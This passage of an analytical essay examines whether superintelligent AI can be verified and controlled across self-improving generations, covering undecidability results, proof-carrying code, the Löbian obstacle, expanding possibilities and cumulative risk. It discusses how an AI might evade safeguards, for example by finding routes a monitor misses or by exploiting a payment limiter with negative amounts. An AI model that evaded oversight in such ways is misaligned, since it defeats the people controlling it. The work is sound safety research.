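In another respect the regress argument is too pessimistic, because a checker can be much simpler than the thing it checks. A program that checks formal proofs only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a listed rule. It can be short enough for several people to read in full, even if the proof has millions of lines. So the regress can quickly reach a checker simple enough for people to examine. This helps with a superintelligence only if there is a proof of its safety to check, and several authors have used theorems about computation to argue that there can't be one.

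### Halting and harm

The oldest of these theorems concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case:

1. Suppose that a program H takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the code of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If H reports that it would stop, D runs for ever. If H reports that it would run for ever, D stops.
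3. Now give D its own code. If H reports that D stops, D runs for ever. If H reports that D runs for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every yes-or-no question about what programs do is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. One example is whether a program ever prints the letter X. His result does not cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines.

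Safety depends on what a program does, so Rice's theorem applies to it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) show that a perfect test for whether a program will harm people could also determine whether any program T stops. The test would be applied to a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. This program harms people if and only if T stops, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

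Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. But they define containment as a strategy that stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A controller that never let the machine do anything would prevent all the harm and still fail this definition. Their proof shows that no strategy can avoid both missed harms and false alarms, which does not rule out control by a laboratory willing to accept false alarms.

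They also compare the task with predicting some of the simplest programs, Turing machines with a handful of internal states. In 2016, the longest-running five-state machine known to stop did so after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about forty others would ever stop. They argue that people who can't settle these cases have little hope of predicting a superintelligence. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case and had a computer check the proof, but there is still no method that works for machines of every size.

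Alfonseca and colleagues consider whether people could restrict themselves to programs that they can verify, as engineers do for train scheduling. They reject this because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program, and would take the state of the world as its input. But some programs in such languages are easy to verify, such as a single line that prints 0. They also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, but a machine with that ability may still have rules about which programs it runs.

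### After the next modification

These results are about a fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to extend them to a system that rewrites itself. The paper is a preprint, released in June 2026 before peer review, so its definitions need checking.

He numbers every program and treats self-modification as an operator, Φ, that maps a program's number to that of its next version. He also fixes a set P of behaviours that count as safe. In Theorem 7 he proves that, under certain conditions on Φ and P, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because preserving that status is a property of what a program does.

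This works only because of the condition on Φ that the next version must depend on what the current program does, not on how its code does it. That is an odd model of self-modification, which consists of editing code. Two programs can behave identically even if one is tidy and easy to improve safely and the other is tangled. One might even contain a proof about its successor. Gumbau Mezquita's definition rules out any modification that would treat the two differently.

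He also requires that the modification make at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers count as unsafe both before and after the modification. A similar proof works if such a program counts as safe and stays safe, so the odd-seeming choice to call it unsafe matters little.

The bigger problem is what he infers from the theorem. He claims that even when people know the current system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be. He then claims that people can certify a system's safety for good only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. Yampolskiy had suggested something similar in 2016, when he compared capability and control to the position and momentum of a particle, which nobody can know exactly at the same time.

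Neither claim follows. In Gumbau Mezquita's own illustration, "safe" means that a program answers every input. The modification leaves it able to answer only the input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. Anyone who knows the current version is safe also knows the next one won't be.

For the dichotomy, the meaning of "safe" stays the same but the modification is different. Each new version depends on the current program's result on the input 0. If the result is even, the next version adds 2 to each of the current program's answers. If the result is odd, or never arrives, the next version never answers any input. This modification meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. If the first program always outputs 0, its successor always outputs 2, the one after that always outputs 4, and so on. The behaviour changes with every version, yet it is easy to prove that every version answers every input.

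Part of the first claim still holds. Suppose programs are numbered, and the current version chooses its successor by outputting that program's number when given 0. A program that always outputs 5,000 clearly answers every input, but its successor is program number 5,000, which could be anything. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every such successor, whether it also answers every input. Much the same applies to an AI that is free to write any successor, so people who allow this can't expect to sort every possible successor into safe and unsafe.

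### A tower of supervisors

Theorem 8 of the preprint concerns using one AI to supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do must be a general AI too. If it also rewrites itself, Theorem 7 applies to it, and so it needs a supervisor of its own. Adding another supervisor leaves the same problem, because nobody has certified the new one.

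He thinks that weaker supervisors do no better, because they can check only part of what a system does. If a supervisor tests generation 1 on inputs 0 and 1, generation 2 on inputs 0 to 2, and so on, each generation could behave perfectly on those inputs and misbehave on the next one. Every generation would then score 100 per cent and still be unsafe. Experiments are needed to measure how much a weaker supervisor misses in practice.

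Neither argument applies to a fixed proof checker. It doesn't rewrite itself, so Theorem 8 doesn't cover it. It is far weaker than the AI, but it doesn't depend on sampling behaviour, because one can learn from a program's code what it does on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, someone who reads a program whose only instruction is "output 0, whatever the input" knows what it will do on infinitely many inputs without running it.

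### Running only what comes with a proof

The undecidability theorems concern a test that gives the right answer for every possible program. Builders can manage with a test that sometimes returns "unknown", as long as they run only the programs that it marks "safe". Take the rule that a program must never output a number above 100, and four candidates:

| Program | Does it obey the rule? | Result of the test |
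|---|---|---|
| A outputs the remainder when its input is divided by 100. | Yes, because the remainder is at most 99. | Safe |
| B adds 1 to its input. | No. Given 100, it outputs 101. | Unknown |
| C looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and outputs 1,000 if it finds one. | Nobody knows. | Unknown |
| D runs C, but replaces any result above 100 with 100. | Yes, whatever C does. | Safe |

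Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether C's number exists, but a builder who uses this test doesn't have to find out. She runs only A and D. She may be giving up a harmless program, but she never breaks the rule. Program D also shows that she can sometimes make a program provably safe without understanding what it does.

She can also require whoever wants a program run to supply the proof, an approach computer scientists call proof-carrying code. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a small fixed program can check it and will always finish. A superintelligence could find the proof for its own successor. Yampolskiy himself wrote that, ideally, every generation of a self-improving system should be able to produce a proof of its safety for outsiders to examine.

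Gumbau Mezquita objects that such an AI could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long, and that there is no general guarantee that re-certifying each new version will succeed. Both points are correct. The AI would be less useful and might one day be unable to improve itself further, but neither limitation makes it unsafe. These limitations could still be decisive if a competitor didn't bother with proofs.

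Unpredictability is another common reason for doubting that proofs are possible. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in ways that nobody can predict. Yet people can prove things about behaviour they can't predict. A grandmaster can't reliably predict a strong chess program's next move, but a programmer can prove that the move will be legal if the program chooses only from a correct list of legal moves. It is harder to say whether "safe for humanity" can ever be defined as clearly as "legal in chess", and whether anyone could find a proof of safety for any superintelligence worth building.

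### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should build AI from components they have proved safe, and combine these only in ways that preserve safety. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether an arbitrary AI is safe once it is built, but developers could still build infinitely many provably safe systems this way.

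Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that every system will stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops because it takes a fixed number of steps, but an AI agent that calls the network in a loop may not. They would add something like a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state, which they compare to mortality.

If a system is certain to stop, developers can in principle test it on every input. This is rarely practical. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs of 80 bits, roughly ten characters of text, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 38 million years. Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Program D works the same way, except that C might never produce a result. If the system is certain to stop, the judge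 always receives an output.

Gumbau Mezquita answers that checking one finite machine does not check whatever it turns into next. Nor can people check all finite machines at once, because a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Checking even a single machine may take impossibly long. These objections apply to trying every input, as the 38-million-year figure suggests. The filter, however, only checks outputs as they arrive, so it doesn't need to try every input or predict anything.

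Successors also cause trouble for the filter because one of the outputs might be the code for a new AI that has no filter. The judge would then have to decide whether arbitrary code is safe, which, by Rice's theorem, it can't always do. It could reject any code that came without a proof of safety, but then the safety of the chain of successors would depend on proof-carrying code. Melo and colleagues also leave the judge's standards for others to define, which they say is the main practical difficulty. They add that making a system stop does not make it aligned.

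### When an AI has to trust its own proofs

So far, people have controlled the proof checker. A self-improving AI may have to decide for itself whether to build a successor, and if it relies on proofs, it runs into a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, encountered this problem while studying agents that approve the construction of similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

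The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let S be any statement T can express.

- If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

T can prove that "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can already prove S. This causes a problem when a superintelligence, Alpha, considers building a more capable one, Beta. Suppose both take an action only if T proves the action is safe.

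1. Alpha knows that Beta will take an action only if T proves it safe.
2. To conclude that Beta's actions will be safe, Alpha also needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
3. Alpha does its reasoning in T. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove this about every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.
4. If T is reliable, it therefore can't prove this, and Alpha can't approve Beta on these grounds.

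Alpha could instead try to prove in advance that each of Beta's actions will be safe, but it would have to foresee those actions, and it wants Beta because Beta can think of things that Alpha can't. Researchers use the term "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself. In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the task as ensuring that the first agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent.

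### Trust that runs out

One solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with an added rule that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same rule about T₁ to T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ includes the rule that whatever T₄ proves is true. That successor can trust one that uses T₃ for the same reason. The AI that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor, so the chain ends after five successors.

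Starting at a higher level allows more successors. An AI that started at level 1,000,000 and modified itself once a second would run out of levels in less than twelve days. But even at a billion modifications a second, 10³⁰ levels would last about 30 trillion years, so the countdown may never matter in practice. It is more of a problem for the theory, because it is hard to believe that a sensible agent should trust each version of itself a little less than the one before.

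There are several other ways around the obstacle. One is a logical device that leaves the level unspecified, so that every AI in the chain can use the same proof system. Another relies on the builders' existing confidence in T. They could design Alpha to run a successor only if it comes with a proof that it will follow the same rules, including the rule to take only actions that T proves safe. Alpha would have to prove what Beta's rules are, but not that T is reliable. This works only if the builders are right about T and nothing in the chain ever has both a reason and a way to get rid of the rules.

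A third possibility is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify itself. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

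The simplest result from Demski and colleagues is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation at the start. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already decided everything never has to trust a later version of itself to work anything out.

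An agent that makes each decision as it comes is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate its own choices. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it is more than two-thirds likely that it pressed red the first time, red looks better the second time. Such an agent might well want to rewrite itself to avoid this.

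Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent will not want to do so if they assume it has no problems of this kind, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions, such as that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. They describe their results as mathematical sketches that are far from practical use.

### From the proof to the machine

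Even a flawless proof is about a mathematical description of a machine. Yampolskiy's 2016 paper quotes the philosopher James Fetzer, who distinguished between the abstract machine in a proof and the physical one that runs the program. In 2014, for example, researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip, which made charge leak between rows. Any proof that assumed memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it was still valid, but that assumption was false for those chips.

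The system's environment is harder to describe than its chip. Yampolskiy also quotes researchers on verified AI who say it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model needs to include. A superintelligence would probably discover some that its makers had left out. The specification could also be wrong. If it says no person may come to harm, someone has to define "person" and "harm" mathematically, and an error in those definitions will pass from one generation to the next even if every proof is valid.

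A successor that understood physics better could write a more accurate model of its own hardware and use it to prove its safety again. But people would then need a reason to accept the new model, and a formal proof can't provide one, because checking whether a model fits the world requires observation.

To show that verification must fail, someone would have to prove that every system above some level of ability lacks a usable proof of safety, or that the proofs grow faster than anyone's capacity to find them. More theorems about all possible programs would not settle the dispute. The most persuasive evidence that verification can succeed would be a working chain of systems, each more capable than the last and each with a proof that a small fixed program can check. If the proofs stayed manageable over many generations and the systems behaved in the world as proved, it would be hard to maintain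 that a system can't verify its successor, though the next model could still be wrong.

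## Whether the space of possibilities keeps expanding

A proof that a successor is safe relies on a model of the world, and the world may come to contain things that the model leaves out. The regress argument holds only if this keeps happening. If new possibilities stopped arising, or if an existing safeguard covered all the new ones, people could finish solving the control problem.

### Three kinds of expansion

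Three different things might expand, and each matters to a different part of the argument:

- **Kinds of system:** Premise 1 says that a superintelligence can build a more capable one. For this to hold at every step, there must always be a more capable design that nobody has built yet.
- **Situations:** A system may meet circumstances in which nobody has tested it. This can happen to a system that never changes and never builds anything, so it supports the claim that no guarantee lasts for ever, with or without successors.
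- **Ways of defeating a safeguard:** Premise 2 says that a method that controls one system need not control the next. For the method to fail, the next system must have a way around it that the first one lacked.

Premise 3 repeats the step without end, so it requires an endless supply of both new designs and new ways around whatever safeguards people have. Either supply could run out while the other continued. Engineers might keep inventing electric motors forever, but cutting the current would still stop every one of them. A lock might stay the same for a century while burglars kept finding new ways to open it.

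### The infinite surface

In Yampolskiy's example, a flight-booking program is easy to test because developers can predict its edge cases, the unusual inputs on which a program is most likely to fail. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that with a more general system, testers can't rule out bugs they haven't found. They may miss an ability because they don't know to ask about it, just as someone might chat with a savant and never learn that he can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head.

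In the same conversation, Yampolskiy said that defenders have an infinite surface to protect, while attackers need only one exploit. Fridman had objected earlier that the options for mass murder are limited, so defenders could concentrate on the few means of killing that any plan would rely on, such as pathogens or nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy answered that the options are limited only by the imagination of whoever lists them. Squirrels planning to kill humans could also list methods, but they would never think of the ones that humans can.

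The infinite surface is less of a problem than it sounds. The flight-booking program also has infinitely many possible inputs, since there is no last date on which someone might want to fly, but one comparison between the departure time and the required arrival time covers them all. The program is easy to check because its developers can define a bad booking in advance. Similarly, a fence has infinitely many points and a goat needs only one gap, but a sound fence can hold the goat because every route out of the field crosses it. The squirrels are a better argument than the infinite surface because they suggest that a superintelligence might find a route that doesn't cross the fence.

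### Discoveries nobody can foresee

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to expect such surprises. His book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in The Marginalian (2011), argues that progress is unbounded. He also thinks nobody can foresee where it will lead, because anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it, as he told the interviewer Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. In 1900, scientists did not know that radioactivity could be a source of energy, so a forecast of energy production could not have included nuclear power. Someone who had somehow learned that it was coming might have predicted that it would prevent global warming. In Deutsch's view, that forecast would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would stigmatise nuclear energy.

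This shows that people can sometimes rule out certain discoveries even though they can't predict which ones will be made. An engineer in 1900 could have said that no future power station would give out more energy than it took in. She would have been right, although physicists later had to count mass as a form of energy for the rule to hold. A safeguard that relied only on her rule would still have worked after the invention of nuclear power.

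Deutsch's view also gives the defenders some support. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, which reason and science can supply. If so, people could always learn how to control the next system, though they might not learn it in time.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) describes how each adaptation enables further ones without causing them. For example, biologists think the swim bladder, which helps a fish control its depth, evolved from a lung that had taken in some water.

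In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door shut. Someone could also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Nobody can deduce one of these uses from another. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection, because no such connections existed. Kauffman and Roli therefore call the number of uses "indefinite". They add that nobody can assign probabilities to outcomes without knowing the full range of them.

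The screwdriver gained a new use because its surroundings changed. An AI could become dangerous in the same way without changing itself. But a rule can cover uses that nobody has listed. A museum that locks a screwdriver in a cabinet prevents uses that people have yet to think of as well as those they already know.

It also matters whether this is impossible in principle or only in practice. *Biocosmology* (2022) says that predicting the development of biological complexity from laws is at least impossible in practice, and notes that some researchers consider it impossible in principle. If it is impossible only in practice, a superintelligence might be able to list possibilities that people can't, and a trustworthy one could help people prepare for them.

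Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work*, gives an equation for how quickly new things appear. Let M be the number of kinds of thing that exist now, and α a number between 0 and 1. The equation counts the combinations of i existing things, multiplies that count by αⁱ so that larger combinations carry less weight, and adds up the results for every i from 1 to M. The sum is

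- (1 + α)^M − 1

new kinds in the next step. If α is 0.01, ten kinds of thing lead to about 0.1 new kinds, a hundred lead to 1.7, and a thousand lead to about 21,000. Growth is therefore very slow for a long time and then explodes.

The same paper makes the far more contentious claim that living things violate the second law of thermodynamics, but the equation doesn't depend on it. The equation is of limited use to the regress argument because it gives only the number of new inventions, and an existing safeguard might cover all twenty-one thousand of them.

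### Programs with no best version

A theorem about computers seems to guarantee that some kinds of improvement never end. In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. Any program for such a problem can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs, and that one can be replaced by another that is faster still. The same is true of memory use.

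This speed-up theorem gives premise 1 only weak support. It proves that such problems exist, but not that they include any problem a superintelligence would care about. The finitely many exceptions could also include every input anyone will ever use.

The theorem doesn't support premise 2. Every program in Blum's series solves the same problem, so they all give the same answers. If the first program never gives a harmful answer, none of the later ones does either. A chain of systems that improved only in this way would continue forever, and every system in it would be as safe as the first.

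### Physical limits

Physics limits what any computer can do. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), calculated the limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a basic operation, and the minimum is shorter if the computer puts more energy into it. A computer with energy E can perform at most

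- 2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting the whole kilogram into energy gives 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because they have to share the energy. The laptop's maximum entropy limits its memory to about 10³¹ bits.

Ordinary laptops fall far short of these figures because almost all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store one bit. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* finds that the limits are lower than this, by three orders of magnitude for computers that do many things at once and nine for those that do one thing at a time.

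A computer with finite memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, so a fixed amount of hardware can't support endlessly many kinds of system. But a finite set of possibilities can still be inexhaustible in practice. Kauffman and Roli point out that there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins 200 amino acids long. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had produced a new one every 10⁻⁴³ seconds since the Big Bang, they would have made only about 10¹⁴⁰ by now.

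Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how far AI is from its ceiling in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it. Better software could multiply effective compute by about 10¹², better chips by about 10⁶, and more chips by about 10⁵ with energy collected on Earth or 10¹⁴ with all of the Sun's energy. The combined factor is about 10²³ on Earth's energy or 10³² on the Sun's. If each generation of AI doubled the effective compute of the one before, the chain could continue for about 76 generations in the first case or 106 in the second.

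Premise 1 would then fail, though only after a great many steps. Yampolskiy accepted on The Great Simplification that resources are finite, but said AI would pass human level well before it ran out of them. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that any ceiling may be far above human ability. If he is right, a ceiling doesn't make the first superintelligence easier to control.

Bostrom's idea of technological maturity extends the ceiling from computers to technology in general. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Such a civilisation would have few important inventions left to make, so its safeguards would rarely have to cover a new technology, but new situations could still arise. Strong chess players, for example, still surprise each other, even though the rules have hardly changed for centuries and determine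 every possible position.

### Why thinking harder may not be enough

A ceiling might also come from a lack of information. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that an AI can't become much more intelligent just by rewriting itself. The paper starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system puts in more effort while recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. But recalcitrance might also rise, for example because the easy improvements come first. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

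Steady growth has no end either, so this part of the argument counts against an intelligence explosion but not against the regress, which can be slow. Benthall's analysis of prediction is more relevant. He considers prediction an essential part of intelligence and identifies four ways to get better at it:

- **Accuracy:** A system can calculate more exactly what its evidence implies, but it can't do better than perfectly.
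- **Speed:** It can find faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior beliefs:** It could start from better assumptions, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- **Data:** It can collect more informative data. Benthall finds no upper bound here, but the system has to interact with the world to get the data.

Benthall argues that an AI that only rewrites its own code eventually stops improving. He concludes that people should worry less about self-modifying machines and more about who can gather and store data, though he calls his argument "not a decisive" one. A successor with more hardware and better sensors could escape two of the limits on improvement. Collecting data would also expose it to new situations, so a limit on one kind of expansion would make another more likely.

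In *the missing half of ai futurism debates*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, considers it quite plausible that fully automated AI research would soon produce systems far better than human experts. But it questions whether having enough of these systems would then deliver science-fiction technologies within a couple of years, since a shortage of capable workers may not be the only limit on technological progress.

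### Different without being smarter

Even a firm ceiling on intelligence might not end the regress. A new strain of influenza can escape an old vaccine without being any better at infecting people. Similarly, a monitor trained on one superintelligence's behaviour might miss misbehaviour by another that is equally intelligent but works differently. Proponents of the regress argument could therefore drop the words "more capable than itself" from premise 1 and claim only that a superintelligence can always build another that existing safeguards don't cover.

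However, the revised argument is weaker. Once intelligence reached its ceiling, the gap that Yampolskiy expects to defeat people would stop growing, and a trustworthy old system would be as capable as any new one it had to check. Nobody would need a new design to get more intelligence, so people could keep and copy one that had worked well. The main sources of surprise would then be new situations and other people's designs.

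### One rule for infinitely many cases

Even if the possibilities do keep expanding, it doesn't follow that safeguards must fail. The series 2, 4, 6 and so on continues forever without reaching an odd number.

A program can have the same sort of guarantee. Suppose that an AI has permission to spend $100 in total, and that all its payments go through a small program. The program keeps a running total, which starts at 0. When the AI asks to pay an amount x, the program follows two instructions:

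1. If the total plus x is at most 100, make the payment and add x to the total.
2. Otherwise, refuse the payment and leave the total alone.

If the AI asks for $60, $50 and $40, the program pays the $60, refuses the $50 and pays the $40. It then refuses everything else.

The total can never exceed 100. It starts at 0, which is within the limit. If it is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the program either leaves it alone or changes it to a number it has just checked. This proof covers every possible series of requests, including an endless one. It holds however intelligent the AI is, and even if a successor takes over halfway through.

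The proof makes assumptions, and an attacker could look for a false one. For example, it assumes x is never negative. Suppose the AI spends $60 and then asks to pay −$50. The program accepts, because 60 − 50 is less than 100, and lowers the total to 10 even though no money has come back. The AI can now spend another $90, which makes $150 in all. Two requests that arrive at the same moment could also break the limit if the program checked both against the old total.

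Programmers can fix both faults by refusing negative amounts and handling one request at a time. They have to find every false assumption, but they don't have to think of every request that an AI might make. A program this small may contain only a few false assumptions, and a system that acts freely in the world may contain far more.

### When the rule has to name harm

The spending limit works because "at most $100" means the same thing whatever the AI does. But the limit doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI could still spend $5 on something terrible, persuade somebody else to pay, or do work in exchange for what it wants. A rule that prevented all harm would have to define harm, including harms nobody has thought of yet.

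The physical limits on computers don't remove this difficulty. Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that, with a detailed enough description of the universe, all of evolution could be treated as a path through a single huge space of possibilities. They reply that what matters in evolution is what things are for, which only becomes apparent at the level of whole organisms. Whether or not this defeats the objection, harm raises a similar problem. The possible arrangements of atoms may be fixed, but nobody can write down which ones are harmful. People describe harm in terms such as injury, theft and deceit, and new inventions keep producing cases that these terms don't clearly cover. Someone in 1900 might have defined theft as taking a thing away from its owner, a definition that doesn't cover copying a secret computer file, because the owner still has the file.

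One way around the problem is to limit the resources a superintelligence can use instead of trying to rule out particular harms. Any plan requires energy, materials or help, so a strict enough limit on these would block even plans that nobody had imagined. But a very strict limit would make a superintelligence nearly useless, and a looser one may not stay safe. If technological progress lets people do more damage with less, as Goertzel argues, an amount of resources that is harmless now could be dangerous later.

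Another way is to keep extending the list of harms. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* describes a method for this and uses Kauffman's term for it. Assessors start with a possibility they understand well, change it slightly, and then change the result slightly, so they can move far from what they know without one large leap of imagination. The method would help maintain a safety rule, but it would not show that the list was complete, and a superintelligence might explore new possibilities faster than the assessors.

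A goal could also cover cases that nobody has foreseen. A doctor who wants her patients to be well doesn't need a list of every disease to recognise that a new one is bad for them. An AI that cared about people in the same way could apply its concern to new situations, and might notice harms before people did. But its makers would have to give it the right goal, and they could not test its judgement on situations that had not arisen.

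Historical tests could provide some evidence about how well definitions cover unforeseen harms. Researchers could write definitions of harm using only what people knew in 1900, then apply them to harms discovered later. "Anything that makes people ill" would have covered radiation sickness, while the old definition of theft would have missed file copying. If carefully written definitions nearly always covered the later harms, that would be a reason to think people could write a lasting rule today.

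Even if a rule has covered every discovery so far, it might not cover the next one. To prove that a rule was permanent, someone would have to show that it covered everything that could ever matter to people and every way of affecting it. Proponents of the regress argument would have to prove that every rule people could write will eventually miss a serious harm. Kauffman and Roli come closest to this, but they argue only that nobody can list the possibilities in advance. A rule can cover cases that nobody listed, as when a programmer writes a spending limit without listing the requests it will apply to.

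## Whether small risks add up to certain failure

A rule that nobody can prove to be permanent could fail at any generation in a chain of AI systems. If the risk of failure were the same in every generation, the rule would eventually fail, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six. But the risk may change from one generation to the next, and whether failure is certain depends on how it changes.

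### The survival formula

Let p(n) be the per-generation risk at step n, meaning the probability that people irrecoverably lose safety at that step, given that they had kept it until then. Failures that people can repair don't count. The chance that safety survives the first N generations is

- S(N) = (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(N)).

If every p(n) is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is finite.

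If the sum is infinite, S(N) shrinks towards zero, because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p) and so S(N) is never larger than e^(−(p(1) + … + p(N))). If the sum is finite, the risks remaining after some generation add up to less than one half, so a chain that gets that far has a better than even chance of never failing. The chance of getting that far is also above zero, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

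Three examples, each starting with a risk of 1 per cent, show how much the pattern matters:

| Risk at generation n | Survives 100 generations | Survives 1,000 | Survives a million | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| Half the previous risk | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by n | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |

In the second case the risks add up to only 2 per cent, however long the chain. In the third their sum grows without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, so failure is certain in the end. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival takes about 10³⁰ generations to fall to one half. At one generation a second, that would take more than a trillion times the present age of the universe. The certainty of eventual failure is therefore little reason to worry about this chain.

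A chain may also end long before then. If Forethought's estimates are right and each generation doubles effective compute, there can be at most about 106 generations. The chance of surviving all of them is 34 per cent if the risk stays at 1 per cent per generation, and 95 per cent if the risk in generation n is 1 per cent divided by n.

Even when the risks have a finite sum, failure can be almost certain. If each of the first fifty generations carries a 20 per cent risk of failure and later ones carry none, the chance that control lasts for ever is about 1 in 70,000.

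### Near-certainty within a century

Yampolskiy's own estimate is extremely high. Lex Fridman introduced him on his podcast as putting the probability that AI will destroy humanity at 99.99 per cent, with many more nines, and then asked him about the next hundred years.

A small annual risk of failure doesn't make failure nearly certain within a century. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of failure over a hundred years. Reaching 99.99 per cent takes a constant risk of about 8.8 per cent a year, which few people would call small. But if there were ten generations of AI a year, a risk of 1 per cent per generation would be enough to reach 99.99 per cent over the same period.

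Yampolskiy expects rapid self-improvement and a widening gap in intelligence, but most of the case for near-certain failure then depends on those forecasts. Someone who rejects them can't arrive at the same probability of failure just by pointing out that risks accumulate.

Info-Tech Research Group asked Yampolskiy in an interview why his figure was not 100 per cent. One reason he gave was that one of his proofs might contain a mistake. This kind of doubt sets a minimum for the chance of survival. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the risk stays at 1 per cent and gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that it halves every time. She should then put the overall chance of surviving for ever at 9.8 per cent, because survival is possible only in the halving case, where its chance is 98 per cent. To be 99.99 per cent sure of eventual failure, she would have to be about that sure that the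 risk doesn't fall in this way.

### When failures share a cause

Each p(n) in the survival formula is the risk of failure at generation n given that every earlier generation was safe, so the formula holds even if failures are not independent.

Suppose one program checks every system in a chain of a hundred. There is a 1 per cent chance that it has a bug that will let a fatally unsafe system through at the first generation, and nothing else can go wrong. The chain therefore has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. An engineer asked beforehand how likely it is that the checker for generation 40, or any other generation, has the bug should answer 1 per cent. But if she then multiplied 0.99 by itself a hundred times, she would get a 37 per cent chance of survival, which is wrong because it counts the same bug a hundred times. In terms of p(n), the first risk is 1 per cent and all the others are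 zero, since a safe first generation shows that the bug isn't there.

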